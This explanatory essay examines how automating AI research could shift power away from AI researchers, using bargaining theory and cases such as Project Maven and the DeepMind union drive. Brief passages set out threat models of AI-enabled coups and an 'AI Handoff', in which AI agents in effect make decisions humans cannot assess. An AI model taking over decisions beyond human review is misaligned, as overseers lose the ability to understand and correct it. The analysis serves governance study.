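# Automated AI research and the bargaining power of AI researchers

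## What is the claim about AI researchers and their power?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They depend on a few thousand researchers, which here means both the scientists who decide what to try and the engineers who build it. These people are scarce, and some have used that leverage to press their employers on matters other than pay, particularly military contracts. The companies, meanwhile, want AI systems to do the research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's announced goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, on the view that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. The claim is that if the companies succeed, researchers will lose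 their say over what the companies build and how people use it to whoever controls the chips and decides which models run.

A company that automates its AI research could end up with far fewer people who know what it is doing or are in a position to object. This could happen even if the research sped up only modestly, so the claim about power doesn't depend on an "intelligence explosion". Much of the writing on automated AI research is about speed. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off such an explosion, and people have argued since about whether that could happen and how fast.

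### How companies make a frontier model

The work starts with an idea, such as a change to the training method, a new source of data, or a more efficient way to do the same computation. Engineers turn the idea into code and test it, typically by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and comparing them. Ideas that do well in these tests go into the large training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, then test what it can do and how it misbehaves.

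Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Public deployment makes the model available to customers. Toner, Beers and colleagues found that researchers often start working with a new model before the public can. They increasingly use it as an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step work by itself with software tools. The report draws on a July 2025 workshop with people from frontier AI companies, government and universities.

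All of this requires compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, and the processing they supply. The steps differ widely in how much compute they need and in who has to agree. Arrangements vary between companies, so the last column below gives only the usual one.

| Step | What researchers do | Compute needed | Who usually approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Form hypotheses, choose which to pursue | Almost none | The researcher or a team lead |
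| Code | Write and correct it, with much help from AI tools | Little | Fellow engineers, who review changes |
| Experiments | Design them, watch for crashes, interpret surprises | A great deal in total, and teams compete for it | Team leads within a budget, research directors above it |
| Large training run | Prepare it, monitor it, repair it | The largest single block | Senior executives |
| Testing | Design tests, judge the results | Moderate | Safety and research leads, who report to executives |
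| Internal deployment | Set permissions, monitor use | Grows with the number of copies running | Research directors or executives |
| Public deployment | Fix faults, watch for misuse | Grows with the number of users | The chief executive and senior staff, under the board |

Toner and colleagues split the research tasks along similar lines. Scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and allocate research compute, while engineers write code, find efficiency gains, and build datasets and the simulated environments used to train models. They warn that the two jobs overlap and that there is little data on how the work is divided. They also list functions outside research, such as raising money and buying or renting hardware. Executives handle these, which matters for bargaining power because a researcher who quits takes her knowledge with her but not the company's chips.

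Experiments that need more compute need approval from more senior people. A scientist can try an idea that needs little compute on her own authority, but a run that uses a large share of the company's chips needs approval from the company's top leaders. Those leaders also hold deployment control, which is the power to decide which models run, for whom, with what permissions and with how much compute.

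On paper, researchers decide little. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of selling shares to the public, describes a structure in which a single share belonging to the seven co-founders' own company will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the board. Employees get a class of stock that votes only "on certain limited matters". On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but that is far from giving employees a say over training runs.

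These facts concern formal authority, the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and researchers have more of that. An executive who approves a training run mostly has to take the researchers' word that the method will work, and cannot carry out the run without them.

### Who has made the argument

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this need spreads power through a society. It argues that AI staff loyal to one leader would remove that need, in an AI company as much as in an army. The paper is about systems that outperform top human experts, far beyond what existed when it was written. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argues more generally that even AI that reliably does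 what its operators want gives them immense power, because they need other people less and less.

In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that AI researchers are an irreplaceable part of the most economically significant process in the world. He says this is why some can command billion-dollar pay packages and why, with no legislation in place, their labour is one of the main influences on what the industry does. But they are working to make themselves obsolete. If they succeed, he tells them, "your leverage goes away first, then ours", because companies will be able to buy chips instead of paying their most expensive workers.

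Lovely thinks the influence researchers stand to lose is already limited, and that it is greater over how AI is used than over the direction of the field. In his view, they can affect whether their employer signs a contract with the Pentagon, but he does not expect them to turn the companies away from automation itself, which he thinks the companies want most. He reports talk of full automation arriving in 2026 but expects it to take longer.

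### The five premises

Power here means what *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* takes it to mean, in a definition that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber: an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Leverage is one source of power. It is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose something if cooperation stopped. In those terms the argument goes:

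1. Researchers have influence over frontier AI companies because they are hard to replace.
2. AI systems will come to do the researchers' work.
3. Researchers whom a company can replace lose that influence.
4. The influence passes to the people who control compute and deployment.
5. This leaves fewer checks on how companies build AI and how anyone uses it.

The claim starts with indispensability. Workers are indispensable when their employer cannot replace them in time and at a cost it would accept. Suppose that only twenty engineers know how to keep a certain training run from failing, and they threaten to walk out in the middle of it. The company's fallback, or "outside option", is what it still gets if the two sides reach no agreement, which here is a late model and a lot of idle chips. The worse that fallback is, the more the engineers can ask for. Their leverage depends little on fame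 or seniority, and they would have much less of it a month after the run had finished.

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of improving AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. Toner and colleagues use a similar phrase more loosely, for any use of AI that accelerates AI research, and deliberately draw no clean line between helping researchers and replacing them. That is reasonable for a report on the pace of progress, but the distinction matters a lot for a claim about leverage. An AI agent that doubles an engineer's output may make her harder to lose, but not if it can get the same work done without her. The workshop participants did not settle how far replacement will go. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

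If AI replaced researchers completely, they would lose their influence almost by definition, because a strike would not hurt a company whose machines already do the strikers' work. Partial replacement is harder to judge, since a few tasks that still need humans could delay everything else.

The influence that researchers lose might pass to governments or chip suppliers, but it seems more likely to go to those who control compute and deployment, because an automated researcher is a program running on the company's own hardware. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that copies of such a program compete with experiments for compute, and that a copy whose ideas are no better than the best human's is not worth running. Whoever allocates the compute therefore decides how many automated researchers to run, what they work on, and whether to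 use them instead of people. Human researchers who disagree with those decisions can leave, but they will need chips to do comparable work elsewhere, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments alone at roughly $800 billion.

The last premise, about checks, rests on what *Liberty by Design* calls implicit guardrails, which are rarely written into an organisation's rules. According to the paper, institutions often avoid illegal acts because employees might refuse to carry them out, and if employees comply, one of them may still alert the public. Full automation would remove both protections. But whistleblowing, unlike refusal, doesn't depend on the company needing the employee, so a researcher who has lost her leverage could still report what she sees, as long as she keeps her job and her access.

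The premise also assumes that researchers use their influence as a check. They also use it to bargain for pay, and they could press for a faster release instead of a safer one. Their loss of influence harms the public only to the extent that they would have used it on the public's behalf.

### Where the power could go

Three outcomes are possible if researchers lose their bargaining power. In one, power goes to the owners and executives who control compute and deployment. They already hold formal authority and would no longer need to bargain with a large staff to exercise it. A government that took control of a company's chips, or gained a veto over its models, could gain the same power.

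In another scenario, AI agents do most of the research, and power goes to a small group of overseers who still set direction, review work and approve major decisions. They might be senior research directors, or officials who work closely with the company. Their power would come from being the last humans who understand the research well enough to steer it, so they would not need to own anything. A chief executive might find a dozen of them harder to defy than several thousand researchers today.

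These two outcomes coincide when the executives oversee the AI agents themselves. A chief executive who directs the agents personally, with no research director in between, has both the right to decide and practical control of the work. Forethought describes the extreme case, in which a single person has access to millions of superintelligent systems.

The remaining possibility is that AI systems make the decisions in practice, so no human holds the power. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) uses the term "AI Handoff" for humans handing significant decision-making power to AI systems. This could happen without anyone choosing it. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce. As research becomes more automated, they expect it to produce less that humans can read and to leave less time for reading it. Executives would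 keep their titles and go on formally approving decisions that AI systems had in effect made.

An AI company might have to decide whether its next model should refuse to help with mass surveillance. If the chief executive can order the refusal removed and the agents remove it, the executives have the power. If the order takes effect only after three research directors agree to it, the overseers have the power. If the agents recommend a training plan that nobody at the company can assess, and everyone approves it because the last ten plans worked, then no person may have decided whether the model will help with surveillance.

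## Why does being hard to replace give researchers power?

The argument assumes that researchers have influence because they are hard to replace. This applies to AI companies a much older idea from sociology and economics, that power at work depends on what each side would lose if the other stopped cooperating. Theories based on this idea also help explain why some people have little say in what their employer does, even when it badly needs them.

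### Power as dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) objected to calling someone powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, and held that this power equals B's dependence on A. B depends more on A the more B wants something A can provide, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the expense and difficulty of switching.

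Dependence is usually mutual. An AI company that wants a better model and knows of only one team able to train it depends heavily on that team. The team depends on the company for chips, pay and colleagues, but less so if three rivals would offer it the same. Each has power over the other, and Emerson called the difference in their power a power advantage.

Emerson meant power as a potential, so the team has it even if it has never made a demand. Outsiders will see it only when the team asks for something the company would rather refuse. Emerson also thought this power could extend beyond the matter that creates the dependence. In his example, a person who needs someone's love and respect can be drawn into crime by them. Similarly, a company that needs its researchers for their code may have to listen to them about military customers.

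Emerson also thought that scarcity mattered more than importance. In his view, people value a baseball pitcher above a centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, not because pitching matters more. If he was right, a researcher could lose her leverage once machines can do her work too, even if the work stays as important as ever.

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues argued that a department has more power than others when it copes with uncertainty, is hard to substitute, and is central, meaning that many other activities depend on it. Coping with uncertainty means dealing with unpredictable events so that others can get on with their work. KBManage's *Strategic Contingency* quotes their example of an engineering department that has power because it quickly repairs the breakdowns that interrupt everyone else.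 Engineers who rescue a failing training run are in a similar position. A payroll office is also central, but it is easier to replace because a company can hire an outside firm to do payroll.

The idea that power goes to whoever controls uncertainty came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier. Hickson's team drew on this idea for a theory they tested in small breweries and packaging factories, where every site had the same easily understood departments. Looking back in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson reported clear results. Saunders later questioned 54 administrators at five universities for *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (1990) and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory.

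In *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, Astley and Zajac (1990) argued instead that a department's power comes from its place in the whole flow of work, which can't be seen by adding up who needs whom, pair by pair. A small team that prepares training data might deal with few colleagues but could still hold up every later step. None of this research studied people whose work a machine was learning to do, so it is useful here mainly for identifying what researchers would have to lose before they lost their influence. For instance, AI agents might take over most of an engineer's routine coding while executives still needed her whenever a run failed in a way nobody had seen before.

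### Two earlier claims that experts would rule

The economist Thorstein Veblen (1921), in *The Engineers and the Price System*, thought that engineers already had the power to control American industry. Factories, railways and power stations had become so specialised and interdependent, he argued, that only engineers could run them, while the financiers who owned them no longer understood the work. He concluded that the owners' rule was "held on sufferance of the engineers", and that a strike by the engineers, a minute fraction of one per cent of the population, would be enough to end it.

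Veblen himself raised the main objection in the last chapter of *The Engineers and the Price System*, which explains why the owners had nothing to fear for the time being. He described the engineers as "a scattering lot of fairly contented subalterns" who were loyal to the existing system, worked piecemeal under orders, and could be fired by their employers. They could stop industry within weeks, but without the support of transport workers and the tolerance of the public, they would only cause a period of hardship.

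He estimated that a takeover would need several thousand engineers, spread across the country and across industries. Frontier AI companies depend on about as many researchers, who could find each other far more easily because they work for a handful of employers. But they are well paid, so they may be no less contented than the engineers were.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that experts gain power through ordinary decisions, without needing to strike. A modern firm, he wrote, has to draw on and weigh information from many people. It cannot count on finding someone gifted enough to learn all the metallurgy, chemistry, procurement and marketing that go into a new car, so it pools what many specialists know. Galbraith called these specialists and managers the "technostructure". *Government and the Corporations*, a New Republic review that largely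 agreed with the book, took its argument to mean that "nameless and faceless managers" now rule.

Critics replied that markets control the technostructure. A commentary from FEE, a free-market advocacy group, pointed out that Galbraith's all-powerful firms were competing for scientists, which they would not need to do if they controlled their markets. In practice, it argued, a big company that fails to innovate goes out of business. Fifty years after the book appeared, the economics blog Digitopoly (2017) judged Galbraith's worries about unchecked corporate power largely wrong.

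That is a good objection to the idea that large firms can do as they please, but a much weaker one to the idea that owners need their specialists, since we would expect firms that need scientists to compete for them. Galbraith's own reasoning implies a greater threat to the specialists. He argued that they shared in decisions because no executive could know enough alone. An executive who can get competent advice on every branch of the work from AI systems has less reason to consult them.

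### What a better fallback does to a bargain

Emerson did not work out what settlement a given amount of dependence leads to. Economists often use a formula named after the mathematician John Nash. Two parties can produce something together, and each has a fallback if they fail to agree. The surplus is their joint output minus both fallbacks, and each side gets its own fallback plus half the surplus:

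team's share = team's fallback + ½ × (joint output − company's fallback − team's fallback)

The economists Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel explain the even split in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993). The two sides take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a small chance that the talks end for good. Because both sides run the same risk by holding out, they divide the surplus about equally. A different fixed split would change the numbers but not the direction of the results.

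Suppose, for illustration, that a research team and its company produce 100 together. Without the team, the company could produce 40, and the team could earn 20 elsewhere. Working together therefore creates a surplus of 40. If they split it equally, the team gets 20 plus half the surplus, which is 40. If AI systems improve enough that the company could produce 75 without the team, the surplus shrinks to 5 and the team gets 22.5. If rival companies automate too, and the team could earn only 5 elsewhere, it gets 15.

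| Situation | Company's fallback | Team's fallback | Surplus | Team gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| The company automates | 75 | 20 | 5 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| Rivals automate as well | 75 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 85 |

The team can lose more than half of what it could bargain for even though it does the same work throughout and joint output stays at 100. AI might also raise joint output. If joint output rose to 140 when the company's fallback reached 75, and the team could still earn 20 elsewhere, the team would get 42.5, slightly more than it started with.

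The last row of the table shows that researchers can lose leverage because of what happens at companies they don't work for. Green, Sand and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this effect in ordinary labour markets. In *The Impact of Unions on Non-union Wage Setting*, they modelled non-union workers who can point to union jobs as an alternative when they bargain. They estimate that union wage spillovers played an important part in lowering wages between 1980 and 2010. Their estimate also includes a separate effect, in which non-union firms match union pay to keep unions out, so not all of it comes from changes in workers' alternatives.

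In the formula the team bargains as one party, whereas most researchers negotiate their pay alone. Stole and Zwiebel mainly study a firm that bargains with its employees one at a time, both in the 1993 paper and in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996). Contracts in their model are not binding, so employees can quit, the firm can fire them, and either side can reopen an employee's pay at any time before production starts. By then it is too late to train a replacement. They had in mind small firms and people important enough to negotiate for themselves, including "key engineers".

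One of Stole and Zwiebel's examples is directly relevant to automation. A firm can produce 6 with one worker and 7 with two, and each worker could earn 2 elsewhere. With one worker, the firm pays her 4 and keeps 2. If it hires a second, it pays each of them about 2.33 and keeps about 2.33. The second worker adds only 1 to output and is paid about 2.33, but the firm still gains because his presence weakens the first worker's threat to leave. In general, firms in the model keep hiring until pay falls to roughly what workers could earn elsewhere. *A Theory of the Firm with Non‐binding Employment Contracts* (Wolinsky, 2000) lets the firm replace workers over time and reaches a similar result for the long run.

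A frontier AI company can't easily weaken its best researchers' bargaining position by hiring substitutes today, because it can't find enough people who could do their work. AI agents might fill that role. An agent could weaken a researcher's position even if it were slightly worse at her job. If running the agent cost less than a second employee's wage, it would also be a cheaper source of leverage, since it wouldn't bargain for a share of the gains.

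Stole and Zwiebel said that their bargaining procedure gives each person their Shapley value, which is the average of what that person adds to the group over every order in which the group could form. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2015), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, showed that the procedure as written does not produce this result. They proposed a different procedure, the "Rolodex Game", that does, so the payoffs in the examples still have a sound basis.

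### Leaving, refusing and disclosing

A researcher can put pressure on her employer by leaving, by refusing a task, or by disclosing what she knows. These work differently, and automation would not weaken them all at the same time.

If a researcher leaves, the company loses all the work she would have done, and a rival may gain it. The bargaining formula describes this threat, which weakens as the company's fallback improves. While she is hard to replace, she can use the threat to bargain over almost anything, including decisions she has no part in.

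A researcher can also stay in her job but refuse a particular task, such as building a tool for mass surveillance. The company then loses only that piece of work, and only if no colleague will do it. It is reluctant to fire her because it needs her for other work. But if an AI agent can build the tool, the company can get it without her, even if no agent could take over her whole job. Researchers could therefore lose the power to block particular projects well before they lose the power to hurt the company by resigning.

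Disclosure works through outsiders such as journalists and regulators, so a researcher can use it even if the company could easily replace her. Its main effect may be that executives drop plans they expect to leak. Automation weakens this threat by reducing the number of people who know about a plan. Suppose, again for illustration, that each person who knows of some abuse has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. With 100 people it is about 63%, and with ten it is below 10%.

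People do not decide independently whether to disclose information. One person's courage can encourage others, and the chief executive may have chosen a group of ten for their discretion. A leak is also much easier to trace among ten people than among 500. But each of the ten would probably know far more than a typical researcher does now, so a single disclosure could do more damage.

### Alone or together

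A company can reassign one engineer's work if she resigns, but it may lose the model if the whole team resigns. Emerson treated forming a coalition as one of the basic ways for weaker parties to correct an imbalance of power, and gave the labour movement as an example. He also wrote that the members a group values most tend to have the best alternatives, so they would be the first to leave. The group therefore gives them status, which can include money, "thus gaining the power to keep and control those members".

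In his numerical example, a group depends on one member at a level of 5, while she depends on the group at a level of only 1. Once she has special status to lose, her dependence also rises to 5 and she loses her advantage. An AI company could use the same method to weaken a coalition among its researchers. The company will make its best individual offers to the researchers whose departure would hurt it most, and these are also the researchers the coalition most needs.

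Researchers might not gain by bargaining together. Stole and Zwiebel compare two cases in which a pair of workers produce 6 together and could earn nothing elsewhere. If either could produce 4 alone, the pair get about 2.67 in total by bargaining separately and 3 as a union. If either could produce only 2 alone, they get about 3.33 separately but still 3 as a union. When one worker can do most of the job alone, the firm can play the two off against each other, and a union prevents this. A union hurts the workers when each produces little alone, because each could then threaten to remove most of the output by leaving, and a union combines those two threats into one.

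AI tools that let half a team do nearly all of its work would give researchers a stronger reason to unionise than they have now. That reason would not last if AI agents later did the whole team's work, because a strike works only if it includes nearly everyone who could do the job.

### Pay and a say over decisions

High pay shows that a company needs a researcher, but it does not give her a say over what the company builds. In the bargaining formula, a team's share is a single number, which it could take as salary, as chips for its own projects, or as a promise to turn down a contract. The company will offer whichever option satisfies the team at the lowest cost. If turning down the contract would cost 30 and a raise of 10 would keep everyone, the company will offer the raise, so the researchers can get it to turn down the contract only if they would refuse the money.

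Each researcher also has a reason to accept a raise instead of pressing the company to drop a contract she dislikes. A raise goes to the person who bargains for it, while dropping the contract benefits every researcher who dislikes it, whether or not they risked anything. So researchers may use less of their leverage on such decisions than they would like to as a group. Very large pay packages make this worse if a researcher forfeits shares when she quits, because she then has more to lose by carrying out a threat to leave. As a result, some of the researchers who are hardest to replace may be among the least able to use their leverage.

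### Someone who would never leave

A hard case for all of these theories is a person whom the company cannot replace but who would never leave. She might run the training system and understand it better than anyone. She believes that if she quit, someone less careful would eventually take over, and her employers know that she believes this.

By Emerson's definition, a researcher who is certain to stay has a great deal of power, since the company depends on her heavily. The bargaining formula implies that she has less. If the team in the worked example valued its alternatives at 0 instead of 20, its share would fall from 40 to 30. Even 30 is too high for someone who is certain to stay, because the formula assumes that either side might break off the talks. A company that is sure she will stay does not have to offer her anything to keep her. Veblen's engineers were in this position. They could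 have stopped the country's industry, but the owners did not expect them to try.

She can still refuse a task, and because she is irreplaceable, the company cannot credibly threaten to fire her. If she will not remove a safety test, and nobody else knows how to remove it without breaking the system, the test stays. She also has influence that involves no threat. If she tells executives that a training run needs another month of checks, they will probably wait.

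Emerson was right that she has power, then, but it comes only from what she is willing to do while staying. If she would also never refuse an order or speak out, and executives could get technical advice they trusted from someone else, her employers could ignore her views on everything except how to keep the system running. Automation would weaken her position even though she never threatened to leave, because once AI agents could run the training system, the company could fire her for refusing to remove the test.

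## What have AI researchers achieved by using their leverage?

Staff at frontier AI companies have tried to use their leverage many times since 2018, mostly at Google and OpenAI. Two attempts had large results. Google gave up a Pentagon contract, and OpenAI reinstated the chief executive its board had fired. Later campaigns against military work achieved much less, even though AI companies were by then offering some researchers billion-dollar pay packages.

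### Project Maven, 2018 to 2019

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone footage, with Google as an early contractor. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that the company would never build technology for war. Several resigned. Google announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019 and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

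The employees had not jointly threatened to leave. A Google DeepMind researcher later said in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that employees' leverage had never been very direct. In this researcher's view, employees use it by pointing out a problem and making a controversial project more and more trouble for the company, until it is no longer worth continuing. Maven was a good target because the contract brought in a tiny fraction of Google's revenue.

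Lovely notes that the data-analysis company Palantir soon took over the contract, and that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's models in classified work through Maven. Google removed its promise on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025.

### The OpenAI staff letter, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later employees published an open letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. The employees wrote that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were going to run. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed.

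Such a threat is normally hard to believe. Few employers could hire 700 people at once, and each person would worry about being one of the few who left. Researchers also need a great deal of compute to continue their work. Microsoft's offer addressed these problems. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of a job for every employee, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised roles that matched their pay. Microsoft also ran the data centres in which OpenAI trained its models and held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have carried on with much the same work. Most of them worked in California, where courts do not enforce non-compete agreements.

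OpenAI's fallback was therefore very poor. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company with a few dozen employees. By 22 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats, including Helen Toner, later lead author of *When AI Builds AI*.

No other campaign by AI staff has won so much so quickly, but this one is a poor example of employees acting as a check on a company, because they used their leverage to help a chief executive defeat the directors who had the formal authority to remove him. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, also wanted Altman back in charge or working for Microsoft. Many employees had money at stake too, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. It is not known how many of the signatories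 would have moved to Microsoft.

### Military contracts at Google and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government. The protesters, some of whom had occupied company offices, wanted Google to drop the contract, but Nimbus continued. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 180,000 employees, so it could easily do without 50 of them.

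Google could also ignore much larger groups. After it dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in 2025, several hundred employees signed a petition against the change. A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork says that Google ignored the petition and had not consulted DeepMind's safety and responsibility team before making the change.

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees later asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of all classified work. Both letters were appeals, and the signatories did not announce that they would stop work if their employers refused. By early May Google and OpenAI had both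 accepted the Pentagon's terms. According to Lovely, so had SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a smaller AI company.

Anthropic did refuse, because the Pentagon would not guarantee that it would keep the company's models out of domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. In response, the government ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the decision to refuse, so employees did not have to force a reluctant company to act.

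Some researchers at Google DeepMind resisted individually. After federal immigration and security officers killed at least two people in January 2026, Alex Turner started a campaign to stop Google from selling cloud services to the agencies involved. In Transformer, an AI news publication, he describes then trying to stop the Pentagon deal. He told colleagues on an internal channel that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had announced changes to the company's AI principles and later claimed in an interview that they had not changed. Many colleagues shared his disappointment. Turner eventually quit, and in *Why I left Google DeepMind* he concedes that he cannot say he won.

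Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer in London, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October 2026. Biddle (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined in 2023 to work on AI that routes electricity more efficiently. Her one-person strike did not change the contract, and probably could not have, because she was withholding work on power grids that the Pentagon had not asked for.

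### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automating AI research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow progress across the industry.

The signatories did not ask their employers to slow down, and they did not say they would stop work if the government did nothing. They wrote that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote more strongly in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

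Several signatories run the companies or their research, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their support probably made the statement harder for officials to dismiss. It also makes the statement a poor measure of leverage, since employees don't need leverage to get their chief executive to sign something he agrees with.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026

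On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

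The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. In his view, talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

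These accounts do not settle whether the dismissed researchers broke a reasonable rule. Either way, OpenAI decided it could manage without three people who knew its safety work well, and a researcher thinking of talking to outsiders would notice that.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, staff at DeepMind's London offices asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. If they succeed, DeepMind will be the first frontier AI company with a recognised union. Reportedly, 98% of CWU members at DeepMind voted in favour, but DeepMind pointed out to Nolan that its employees as a whole had not voted. Middle East Eye reports that hundreds of workers voted to unionise.

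The organisers want to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. They also want Google to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The employee writing for ZNetwork also lists assurances about redundancies caused by automation as an aim.

A right to refuse would do less than it seems to. The same writer points out that modern models can be useful for purposes nobody had in mind when training them, so engineers can contribute to a military system without intending to. An engineer who improves Gemini, Google's main AI model, improves it for every customer. She could refuse to adapt it for a drone, but she might have to stop working on Gemini to keep her work away from the military altogether.

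#### Research strikes

The organisers have discussed a "research strike". A DeepMind worker told The National (2026) that staff might hold one, in which they would stop improving Gemini. In the version Lovely quotes from *The Guardian*, they would hold back work likely to make a big difference to the product but continue with minor updates, so that managers would not notice who was taking part.

This would be a clever use of the researchers' position, because managers can count someone's hours or code changes but can't easily tell whether she has stopped having good ideas. But research often fails anyway, so if Gemini improved slowly for three months, managers might not know whether a strike was to blame, and they would have little reason to make concessions. The organisers would therefore have to announce the strike without revealing who was taking part. British law protects strikers from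 dismissal only if their union has held a proper ballot, so researchers who secretly held back work without one would be taking a considerable risk.

#### From the May request to a ballot

Google rejected the request but agreed to talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. According to Reuters (2026), this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that rules on union recognition, to compel Google to recognise them. They applied to the committee in November.

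In the same month, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that unions will represent 1,200 DeepMind employees if more people vote yes than no in an upcoming ballot. Nolan put the number at about 1,000 in May, and the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives "over 1,000", which is consistent with both figures. Steinhorn's figure is probably the better estimate of how many people can vote, since it is the most recent and refers to the ballot itself.

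The organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 will vote and that most of those will vote yes. Just over 300 yes votes could therefore be enough for recognition, but a strike by 300 people would leave Google with most of its London researchers, as well as those it employs in other countries.

#### What the union could bargain over

Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that when DeepMind turned down the request in May, a spokesperson described it as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday". The employees Steinhorn interviewed say the company now argues that the law does not entitle them to negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

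The company has a strong legal case. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, British law requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other matters. None of the organisers' main demands concerns those three subjects, so they would have to get Google to discuss them voluntarily, perhaps by threatening to strike. But a lawful strike must concern something like the terms of people's employment, so a demand for the right to refuse certain work would probably be a safer reason to strike than a demand that Google cancel a contract.

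#### The lifelong ban on criticism

When Liguori resigned, she also revealed that her contract banned her for life from criticising the company. Colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of them joined an internal discussion. One employee thought the clause was meant to intimidate people, even if no court would enforce it.

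Google responded quickly. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that an executive told staff the company does not apply the restriction to former employees, and that Google removed the lifelong part from contracts for new hires. But IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported in early November that existing contracts had not changed. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, Google was considering changing those too.

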